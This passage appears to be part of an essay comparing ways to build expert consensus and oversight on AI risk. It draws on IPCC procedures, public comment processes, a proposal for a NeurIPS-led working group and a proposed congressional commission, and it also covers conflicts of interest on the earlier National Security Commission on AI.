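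Published dissent lets readers see what a consensus text leaves out. IPCC authors seek agreement through discussion instead of voting, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). Where they can't agree, they use a fixed scale of likelihood terms and may attach dissenting comments. They can also veto government changes to the summary for policymakers that misstate the science. Critics of the IPCC say that seeking consensus still leads authors to play down extreme outcomes. This is a bigger problem for AI, because experts disagree most about extreme risks. When the *International AI Safety Report* attributes a view to "some experts", readers can't tell how many hold it.

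*Open comment* brings in people the authors didn't think to ask. The IPCC puts each report through several rounds of outside review. But companies have more staff to write comments than anyone else. In 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied over 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 comments on them, and found that agencies appeared to change the final rules to suit businesses but not other groups. Open comment works best if the authors also invite or pay people who would otherwise stay silent, and publish their reasons for each change.

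Whether a panel is balanced depends on which characteristics the organisers consider. The IPCC's bureau looks at expertise, region, gender, institution and discipline. A panel on AI could be balanced on all of these and still consist entirely of people with the same funder. Organisers could fairly easily add funding and past employers to the list. Balancing opinions is riskier, because a panel with equal numbers on each side can make a fringe view look respectable.

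A scientific society could bring the experts together instead of a government. Bommasani, who also led the writing of the California report, proposes NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which over 16,000 people attended in 2024. It would start with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after. Bommasani suggests that early work cover which tests of models to trust and how to set thresholds. Both are good choices because companies would otherwise have the most influence over these technical details. However, NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding, and industry researchers help lead it. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage these conflicts of interest as it does in peer review, but it can't hand off its whole budget the way a reviewer with a conflict can hand a paper to a colleague.

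A congressional commission would have more authority. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes one that would include congressional leaders, former officials, independent experts, public interest groups and AI developers, and would have six months to make its first report. It would examine the government's role, developers' duties, information sharing and international agreements. Baird's main precedents are the commissions that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission could subpoena witnesses and documents, which no author of an expert report on frontier AI has been able to do. With the same power, an AI commission could read incident records that companies now release when they choose.

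The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, is a less encouraging example of independence. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and connected entities had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chair. CNBC found no sign that he had broken ethics rules, so a new commission would need stricter ones, including public disclosure of members' investments.
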